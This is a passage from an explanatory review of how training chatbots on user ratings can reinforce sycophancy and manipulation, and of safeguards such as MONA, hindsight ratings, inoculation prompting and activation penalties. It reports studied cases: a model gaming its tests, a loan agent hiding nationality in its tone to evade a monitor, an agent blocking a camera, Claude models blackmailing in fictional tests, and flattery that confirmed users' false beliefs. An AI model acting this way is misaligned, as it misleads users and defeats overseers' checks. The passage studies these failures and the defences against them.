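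Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people who are trying to get something done will notice. This is plausible for code, which a programmer can run, but the headphone customer can't check how long a refund takes before she rates the chat. Even with code, users might send fewer dissatisfied messages because the edits are better or because the replies make them less inclined to complain, and the company would record the same improvement in either case. Nothing in Cursor's account suggests that Composer learned to discourage complaints.

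Cursor's team expects future agents to work for hours between messages, so users would judge a finished result instead of single edits. That would bring the score closer to what users care about, but users would also have more work they hadn't watched. Cursor is also exploring versions trained on one organisation's reactions. Such a model could learn that organisation's coding style, and perhaps which explanations its reviewers tend to accept unchecked.

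### Rewarding hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Meta's researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict this reaction. Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in the training data.

They chose hearts partly because people who give more of them tend to come back. Among new users, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of replies given a heart on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. For a thumbs up, the figure was 5%. Enthusiastic people may do both, so this doesn't show that earning hearts makes people stay. But a score for single replies can still reflect a company's interest in retention if the company chooses the score for that reason.

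The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted. The helpfulness and safety scores kept their weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from users in a live test. The safety column shows how often each version gave unsafe replies to a separate set of test prompts.

| Version | Weight of hearts | Change in hearts received | Helpfulness score | Safety violations |
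|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

Meta assigned users at random to versions that were otherwise the same, so this is strong evidence that training on real users' reactions changes how people react. The larger gain, 28%, amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95% interval from under 1% to about 19%. Even that interval may be too narrow, because it treats every prompt as independent although one user may give many hearts. The paper's introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained, but the version with the 28% gain scored 16% lower on helpfulness.

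The trained models became more cheerful, said goodbye more often, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. If that held in the live test, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 7% of the aggressive version's gain. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, which is harder to measure and less clearly a fault.

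Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may value warmth more than correctness. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. A cheerful statement about refunds could therefore score equally well whether it was true or false. The researchers didn't measure deception, so their test doesn't show whether false statements became more common.

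The researchers also propose using the reward model to decide which versions of the chatbot to release. Across ten earlier versions, the reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. They recommend combining it with checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety, since on its own it would mainly favour a positive tone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave users' approval a large role in both training and a release decision when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. To correct this, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April. The next day it began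 restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

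An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen with no change in what users like. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering reply 0.3 higher. If ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the overall advantage of flattery is 0.3w − 0.2(1 − w). If the model starts equally likely to give either reply and β is 0.1, then under the formula for the best policy, the share of flattering replies is 18% when w is 0.1, 38% when w is 0.3 and 62% when w is 0.5. The share more than doubles as w rises from 0.1 to 0.3, although the honest reply still has the higher overall score at both values.

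OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. OpenAI released the model because of the users' positive reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

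*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions, and OpenAI chose the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety to test with some of its users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of a version known as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure inside the company. OpenAI released HH over the objections of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which said that it did too much to keep conversations going and to validate people.

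The ratings could thus reinforce flattery during training, and the choice among finished versions could favour it again. This choice resembles the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied, in which selection among learners can reveal a hidden incentive. A single choice among a few candidates has a much weaker effect than repeated selection, but a company that updates its chatbot several times a year makes such choices repeatedly.

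Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to one cause, too much weight on exchanges that users had liked, whereas OpenAI publicly blamed a combination of changes. Neither account mentions a comparison with a version trained in the same way except for the thumbs signal, like the comparison Meta made with hearts. The change to the standing instructions relieved much of the problem before OpenAI restored the earlier version, so the behaviour depended on the text the model read as well as its weights.

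The new signal also can't have caused flattery that came before it. In March, people were already writing to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to say that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March and was among the last couple of updates that Altman called too sycophantic.

Users' preferences may have shaped those versions in another way. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day. Versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Their popularity therefore seems to have come from something other than greater ability, and a more agreeable manner is a plausible explanation.

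This is the best-documented case in which users' approval appears to have made a widely used chatbot worse, but it is weaker evidence of learned manipulation. A model that praises everyone's business ideas has learned what people like to hear, but nothing published about the update suggests that the model targeted susceptible users or changed tactics when flattery failed.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if tests on users look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to expert testers' judgement, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The theory of optimisation horizons suggests that this change would penalise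 flattery that users later regret, but could also reward attachment. Fortune (2025) reported that experts thought a full solution would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

OpenAI still had commercial reasons to please users. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with people and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company watches whether people return because it shows that they find ChatGPT useful. A target for employees can influence which training signals they choose and which candidate model they release, even though it isn't a reward in training.

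### What users of Claude rate highly

Sharma and colleagues looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. One language model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest for three kinds of risk:

- *Reality distortion*: the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms that the neighbours are spying on her.
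- *Value judgement distortion*: the user hands moral judgements to Claude, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion*: the user hands over decisions that depend on her values, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

The ratings measure what a conversation could do to a person, because the researchers usually couldn't see what happened afterwards. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The most common was severe reality distortion, at 0.076%. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

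Claude usually distorted reality by agreeing with what the user already believed, and seldom by inventing facts, so much of this distortion isn't manipulation. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, so many of these conversations became more extreme. In conversations about moral judgements, users nearly always asked Claude for a verdict. This pattern resembles Williams and colleagues' therapy setting more than the refund chat, in which the chatbot introduces the false claim.

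To see whether people like such conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. All three kinds of risky conversation received a larger share of thumbs up than the average rated conversation. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it isn't just because people give higher ratings to conversations about relationships than to those about code.

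Some conversations contained signs that the harm had already happened. When users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by confronting a supposed conspirator, the share of thumbs up was still above average. It was far below average when users had acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't theirs. But researchers often identify these last two cases by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me". Someone who has just written that is unlikely to press thumbs up, so the low ratings are partly a result of how the cases were identified. Users who are still deceived don't know they have been harmed, so their ratings can't warn the company.

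### A reward model that didn't take sides

Training directly on these ratings could reinforce the distortion, so Sharma and colleagues checked what an actual reward model favours. They had a language model write 3,600 conversations in which the next reply could easily take over the user's judgement, and kept the 360 most likely to draw such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. They then used a reward model of similar size, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best reply to each conversation.

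Picking the best of 32 replies did not much change the rate of distorting ones. To show how far selection could have moved the rate, the researchers also simulated one selector that always chose distorting replies when it could and another that always avoided them when it could. The result counts against a simple account in which users enjoy distortion, the reward model learns this preference, and training then spreads it. At least one of these steps failed here, perhaps because this reward model learned from more than users' immediate reactions.

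This result doesn't show that the reward model is safe, though. Sharma and colleagues point out that the reward model sometimes preferred the distorting reply and didn't reliably discourage such replies. An unchanged average can also hide opposite effects on different prompts, as in the tests by Shapira and colleagues. Best-of-32 sampling can also pick only from the replies the model writes. A reply that the model gives 1% of the time is missing from 72% of sets of 32 replies, but it would appear often in reinforcement learning over millions of samples.

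It is also doubtful that the labels pick out only harmful influence. In one published example, a user with a report due hasn't eaten by early afternoon, can't think straight and asks the chatbot to decide for her. The reward model gave 0.838 to a reply that simply told her to stop and eat, which was labelled as distorting. It gave −0.139 to a reply with much the same advice that ended by handing the decision back to her. Many people would also prefer the first reply. If the test contains many such cases, it measures a preference for directness as well as for harmful influence, and training could affect the two differently. The researchers also found that their automatic grader sometimes labelled replies inconsistently for no apparent reason, which could make a real preference harder to detect.

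### What observation leaves open

Usage records make it hard to identify causes. In the rated conversations with Claude, moderate and severe risks became more common over the year and rose sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A new model might have learned to please people at their expense, but the rise continued for months instead of jumping at the release, and signs of vulnerability among users increased too. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have reduced complaints about plain errors, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the trend to any one of these causes.

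Reports of harm have the same weakness. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened with a less agreeable chatbot, or whether training on ratings made ChatGPT behave as it did.

A rating also doesn't show how the user would have rated a different reply. Someone who thanks Claude for confirming her suspicions might have been just as grateful for a kind and honest answer. People who seek reassurance may give more thumbs up whatever they hear, and people who dislike flattery may leave without rating anything. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by randomly choosing who would talk to a flattering model. Live comparisons such as Meta's also assign users at random, but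 companies run them mostly to measure approval and use.

Each rating and transcript covers a single conversation. The headphone customer's five-star rating stays in the records even if she learns a month later that refunds take five days. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations one at a time, so they couldn't see whether someone returned more dependent or stopped trusting the chatbot. They therefore treat their counts of harm that had already happened as a lower bound.

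Companies hold records that could answer some of these questions, and governments have begun to demand them. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for documents on subjects including sycophancy and user retention. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that eight states sued the company in October, alleging that it built ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to gain users' trust and then abused that trust. OpenAI replied that its protections for young users are among the best in the industry, though no system is perfect. The lawsuits concern what the company designed, and an allegation isn't evidence of what a model learned. But if the reward weights and test results for each candidate version became public, they would show much more about the role of ratings than any number of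 chats.

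## Tests of training safeguards

A company could stop training a model on ratings that reward manipulation, but the model also learns from those ratings what people find useful. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep training on them without spreading the manipulation.

A tactic spreads only if it occurs, raises the score, changes something lasting and carries over to new situations, so a safeguard can work by preventing any one of these. People can delete lessons that a system stores as text, but when the lessons are in a model's weights, a company can often do little more than go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Most training safeguards therefore target one of the other three conditions rather than the lasting change.

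Filters and added safety data didn't reliably protect simulated therapy users. Reward models designed to resist hacking either kept a biased keyword or lost quality. Release checks like those OpenAI promised can block the release of a finished model, but they don't change what its training rewards.

### Leaving the user's state of mind out of the score

To penalise bad influence, a developer would first have to specify which beliefs and preferences a customer ought to have. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try instead to remove any incentive for the AI system to change them. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

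In the causal diagrams described earlier, such an incentive needs a path of arrows from the action to the reward through the delicate state. A path-specific objective calculates the reward with this path cut. An ordinary agent picks the action a that maximises E[R(S_a, Z_a)], where Z_a is the delicate state that results from the action and S_a is everything else. The modified agent maximises

E[R(S_a, Z_d)]

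where Z_d is the delicate state that would have resulted from some default action d. Z_d is the same whatever the agent does, so changing the delicate state earns it nothing. Developers can estimate Z_d by simulating a policy they trust, by using a rule for how the state normally changes, or by holding the state at its starting value.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects the 10 points. The modified agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the modified agent takes the short way, because it responds to changes in the delicate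 state (here, the person's position) but has no incentive to cause them.

They also tested the method in the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had used to study hidden incentives. They treated readers' preferences as the delicate state, but not readers' loyalty to the site, since a site may fairly earn loyalty through good service. The researchers changed the scores used to choose which recommenders to copy. In one version, they calculated them as if readers' preferences had never moved. Preferences then drifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time.

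But preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift, because the simulated readers always became more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability is hard to prove and was an unstated assumption of several earlier proposals.

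The method fits a refund chatbot less well than a recommender. Suppose the developer treats the customer's beliefs about refunds as delicate and scores every reply as if the customer held the beliefs an honest reply would have produced. The chatbot then gains nothing when a customer believes the six-week line. But it also gains nothing when a customer believes an honest explanation, and the score would assume the customer was just as well informed if the reply were gibberish. A chatbot is useful mostly because it changes what people believe, so the developer would have to protect something narrower, such as the customer's confidence in her own judgement. The developer would also need a good simulator or strong assumptions, because no experiment can measure such a score directly beyond a single step.

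### Keeping later rewards away from earlier steps

Some tactics take several messages. The chatbot might first ask the customer whether she still has the original packaging, so that a return begins to seem like a chore, and mention six weeks only later. Reinforcement learning normally credits an early message with what follows it. The update for message i multiplies ∇ log π(y_i | x_i) by

r_i + γ·r_{i+1} + γ²·r_{i+2} + …

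where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. If γ is 1 and the third message earns a point for avoiding the refund, the question about packaging gets a full point too.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace this sum with r_i + A_i, where A_i is an overseer's approval of the step. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Training works as follows:

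1. The agent takes a step, such as sending one message.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the step will be for the rest of the task and scores it, without seeing what it leads to.
3. Training makes the step more or less likely according to this approval and any reward the step itself earned.
4. Training treats the next step in the same way and passes none of its reward back.

The avoided refund therefore can't reinforce the question about packaging, even if the overseer never suspects a trick. The agent can still learn multi-step plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer when the agent takes it.

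Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. The first two used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both methods received the same scores at each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first environment, the agent wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward when it passed those tests. A language model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the agent earned less reward in training, but its programs did much better on proper tests the researchers had held back.

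The second environment was the loan task that Smith and colleagues discuss, in which a model came to describe some applicants more critically. The agent summarised each application, then made a decision using only the summary. The correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. In one example, a Welsh and an English teacher had identical finances, with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The ordinary agent praised the Welsh teacher's low ratio of debt to income, but warned that the English teacher had very little money to spare. When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not. The MONA agent scored about as well as was possible without using nationality.

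The researchers once mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, but the ordinary agent still left nationality out and encoded it in its tone. They suggest the model already tended not to mention nationality, so the concealment may have had little to do with the monitor.

In the last environment, a simple agent moved boxes around a grid. A camera monitored a hole and ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole to score twice, but an agent that looked only one step ahead did not. When approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise the researchers found a horizon at which it succeeded without cheating.

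MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on what happens after the agent acts. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a second, unchanging model, the agent learned to signal an applicant's nationality to that model through the tone of its summary. A company could make the same mistake by letting its overseers see which chats ended without a refund. Choosing among trained versions of a model by how many customers return could also reintroduce optimization over a long horizon.

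The drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't foresee its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 by DeepMind's AlphaGo in a 2016 game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

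MONA's greater weakness here is that manipulation often takes only one message. The six-week line is rewarded in a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve sycophancy of this kind. They also show that the agent keeps an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval. Most of the harm in the therapy and booking simulations came from conversations with only one or two replies, so MONA would have prevented little of it.

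### Rating a reply after its consequences

A false claim in a single message earns a good rating because the customer rates what she expects to happen, and the message shapes her expectation. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to predict what the customer will do after the chat and what will result. The rater sees this simulated outcome before giving a rating and takes it into account. The reply can still affect the outcome by changing what the customer does, but it can't make a bad outcome look better than it is.

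In the main experiment, a chatbot advised a shopper who needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see the features of the three products. The shopper's true utility was 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if the product they bought lacked the feature. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Llama-3.1-70B played the shopper, simulated the outcome and gave the ratings used to train smaller Llama models.

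Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while true utility fell below zero. In one example, a chatbot trained this way told a shopper that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A chatbot trained on ratings given in hindsight told the shopper that none of the three had it.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of model with 200 people, who learned after their decision whether the product met the requirement.

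| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two models got almost equal ratings straight after the chat, so a company that collected only those ratings couldn't have told which model was misleading its customers. This safeguard is also the only one here with a study of people that measured whether they ended up better off.

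The test was still narrow: it used only ten scenarios with replies written in advance, and adding participants doesn't make up for so few conversations. On a separate benchmark, hindsight training reduced the measure of sycophancy only from 0.685 to 0.667, though made-up answers to questions fell more clearly. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

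Hindsight also depends on which outcomes the simulation shows. In the human study, people who bought nothing found out nothing further, so a chatbot could have talked them out of a suitable purchase without losing points. The simulated booking service learned a similar tactic when a filter stopped it from lying. For a refund chatbot, the simulation would have to show the customer both that the crackle hasn't gone away and that she could have had her money in five days.

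The two approaches conflict on whether approval should depend on outcomes. In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues argue that hindsight simulation could encourage multi-step strategies. They expect that predicting usefulness in advance, combined with some other remedy for manipulation within single messages, will be safer for systems much more capable than people. A shop's chatbot can tell its most profitable lie in one sentence, so hindsight addresses the more immediate problem there. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same manipulative task.

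### Asking for the behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting is meant to change what a model learns without changing the reward or replacing the training examples. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to each training example, then removes the instruction when the model is deployed. A company that trained on five-star refund chats might add "Say whatever will stop the customer from returning the goods". The model should then learn to mislead customers when told to, rather than always.

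In a simple demonstration from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example carried the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English but still often used capitals.

They suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In a simplified case where the model has one adjustable number for the behaviour, imitating an example raises that number by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to the behaviour. An instruction that raises p from 1% to 80% reduces 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.20.

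Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually protected better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. But the explanation is probably incomplete, because in a fifth case the instructions reduced the cheating the model learned even though none of them had made it cheat before training.

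Wichers and colleagues tested the method on four unwanted behaviors, including writing code that passes only the visible test. Even when every training example cheated in this way, two of four instructions produced a model that solved more problems than it had before training. In another test, a model learned from persuasive but abusive replies to online debates. Most instructions to be abusive made its later replies less abusive and slightly more persuasive.

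The sycophancy test is more relevant to manipulation. Gemma 2B, a small model, was trained on conversations in which the user proposed a correct answer to a maths problem and the assistant praised it and agreed. This training also taught the model to agree with wrong answers. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this tendency, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Most instructions to praise the user didn't reduce agreement with wrong answers. A developer therefore has to know which behaviour to inoculate against and then try several wordings.

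Wichers and colleagues also report that the protection may weaken with longer training, and that two of six models became more willing to misbehave when asked. They tested only models trained to imitate fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the instruction could make the model misbehave more often during training, so the reward would reinforce more misbehavior. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, describing cheating as acceptable reduced its spread to unrelated situations but did not stop the cheating itself.

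An instruction can also stop a bad behavior from spreading without removing the behavior itself. Tan and colleagues trained models on code with hidden security flaws, which normally makes a model malicious on other subjects. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost removed this wider malice, but the models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent. A refund chatbot trained the same way might behave well on other subjects and still falsely tell customers that refunds take six weeks.

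The most serious risk is that the behaviour remains and a cue can trigger it. Tan and colleagues found that several instructions could still trigger malicious behaviour, including "You write insecure code", which had not appeared in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models inoculated in this way still gave misaligned answers under some harmless instructions. A safety test without those instructions would miss the problem. A shop that tells its chatbot to keep returns low might trigger the behaviour without knowing it.

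### Acting on a model's internal activity

Some methods from 2026 look for signs of a bad strategy in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it works. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, reduced the reward when they found such signs. They let two small models edit the tests that graded the models' programs. They found a "shortcut" direction in the models' internal activity by comparing pairs of ordinary sentences that differed only in whether they described an illegitimate shortcut. They then scored each attempt by how far its activity lay along this direction.

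This score picked out cheating very well. Given one attempt that cheated and one that didn't, it ranked the cheating one higher 97% of the time, while directions for features such as formality did little better than chance. During training, the researchers lowered the reward r of each attempt to

r′ = r − α · max(z, 0)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the attempt's shortcut score exceeds the average for its group. They set α to 2, so an attempt two standard deviations above average loses four points, more than the 3.5 that a program could earn. They report that this suppressed cheating more robustly than removing the shortcut direction while the model wrote its attempts.

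The same experiments show why models need to be able to earn rewards honestly. The models first tried to rewrite the tests, failed, and went back to solving the problems. When too few of their honest solutions earned a reward, they returned to the tests and found a rewrite that always passed. Limiting the number of honest solutions that counted made them return sooner. With easier problems, one of the two models never went back to cheating. A refund chatbot whose honest answers can also earn five stars may likewise gain less from the six-week line, though nobody has tested this.

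How long such an effect lasts depends on whether it changes the weights. Wu and Tang's penalty changes what the model learns, so nothing needs to keep running after training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) instead cap a finished model's activity along a direction linked to cheating whenever that activity passes a threshold. This significantly reduced cheating in long programming tasks with little loss of ability, and directions found in code also worked on tasks in ordinary language. But the weights don't change, so the protection ends as soon as an operator turns the cap off.

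Unlike the cap, a penalty in training carries the risk that a capable model will learn to disguise its activity. Meek and colleagues warn against training a model on the output of an internal monitor for this reason. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction hardly moved during ordinary training or when models learned to cheat, but neither gave the models an incentive to disguise it.

It is also unclear whether a shortcut detector would detect manipulation. Wu and Tang also tested a direction for deception, which tracked cheating on code less closely than the shortcut direction did. A chatbot that has learned to reassure people might activate neither direction.

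### Teaching reasons for good behaviour

Developers can also try to make manipulation rare before training rewards it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three such tests, in which a model could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

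The team first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then rewrote the training answers so that the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. When they used nearly three times as much of this data (about 85 million tokens), the rate fell to about 1%.

A much smaller dataset, of 3 million tokens, did just as well. In it, users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas they face, and the assistant gives thoughtful answers in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The assistant takes no action itself, so these chats look very different from the tests. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, and the rate rose to 19% when the team left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

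The training on advice also improved the model's results in a broader automated audit, but training on scenarios like the tests did not. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like scenarios can therefore hide a problem without solving it. They add that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

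Training on documents can have a similar effect. Texts about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how a model should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The two could end up with different values.

Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, gives a less hopeful account in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

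The two accounts are partly compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training carried over badly, and they succeeded only after trying many datasets on models that were no longer Anthropic's newest. Their measured result is better evidence than Lindsey's judgement that values can carry over to a different situation. But Lindsey's judgement covers more of what Anthropic has tried, so it is a better guide to what a developer should expect from a typical attempt.

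*Teaching Claude Why* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a test scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. This also supports the more cautious view, because if a model's good values are partly tied to a character, they may weaken when a shop gives its chatbot a new name and personality.

Neither account shows what happens when a reward favours manipulation. Kutasov and colleagues report that the improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the comparison model, which lacked the extra training, also became better behaved then, so the rewards probably did not favour worse behaviour. In the earlier example, better starting values help much less if the later reward is strong. Suppose value training cuts the starting share of manipulative replies from 1% to 0.01%, and manipulation scores 0.4 higher than honesty. At β = 0.1, the optimal share falls from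 36% to about 0.5%, but at β = 0.05 it falls from 97% to 23%.

### Automated searches for training fixes

In work from 2026, Anthropic also used Claude to look for training methods that reduce particular failures. Claude read the literature, proposed a method and data, trained a model, tested it and tried again. It worked on ten failures, including sycophancy and deception, and closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For deception in a small model, its methods closed 85% of the gap on average. Proposals from six experienced researchers, who couldn't revise them after seeing results, closed 20%.

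Nearly all of Claude's proposals for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own answers that didn't flatter the user. To get cleaner examples, Claude adjusted the model's internal activity while the model wrote them. Training on these examples then built the effect into the weights, so the model no longer needed the adjustment.

The best methods also worked on tests that Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, training on about 2,000 examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

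Anthropic did not test whether these gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, during which a reward for pleasing users could undo them. The scores also come mostly from benchmarks, which can miss manipulation aimed at a few users. A model that targeted only 2% of simulated users had passed ordinary sycophancy tests. The search can also reward research agents for cheating. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work, such as fetching the test answers or reporting only the best results.

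The table compares the main methods by the condition they are meant to break and the behaviour on which researchers have tested them.

| Safeguard | Condition it targets | Test | Result | Tested on manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objectives | Success raises the score | Simulated news recommender | Readers' preferences drifted less, but still drifted | Partly: unwanted influence on simulated readers |
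| MONA | Success raises the score, for tactics of several steps | Writing code, judging loans, moving boxes | Prevented the cheating that ordinary training produced | No: other reward hacking |
| Hindsight ratings | Success raises the score | Shopping advice, with 200 people | Regret rate of 23% instead of 64% | Yes: false claims to shoppers |
| Penalty on shortcut activity | Success raises the score | Two small models that could edit their tests | Less cheating than with steering during generation | No: cheating on code |
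| Inoculation prompting | Behaviour carries over to normal use | Imitation of examples with bad habits | Habits weakened, but some instructions brought them back | Partly: sycophancy in a small model |
| Activation capping | Behaviour occurs, while the cap is on | Long programming tasks | Less cheating, with no change to the weights | No: other reward hacking |
| Training on ethical advice | Behaviour occurs | Fictional blackmail, sabotage and framing | Misbehaviour fell from 22% to about 1% | Partly: blackmail, but with no reward for it |
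| Automated search for fixes | Behaviour occurs | Benchmarks for ten failures | Closed 26% to 96% of the gap | Partly: sycophancy and deception, but with no reward for them |
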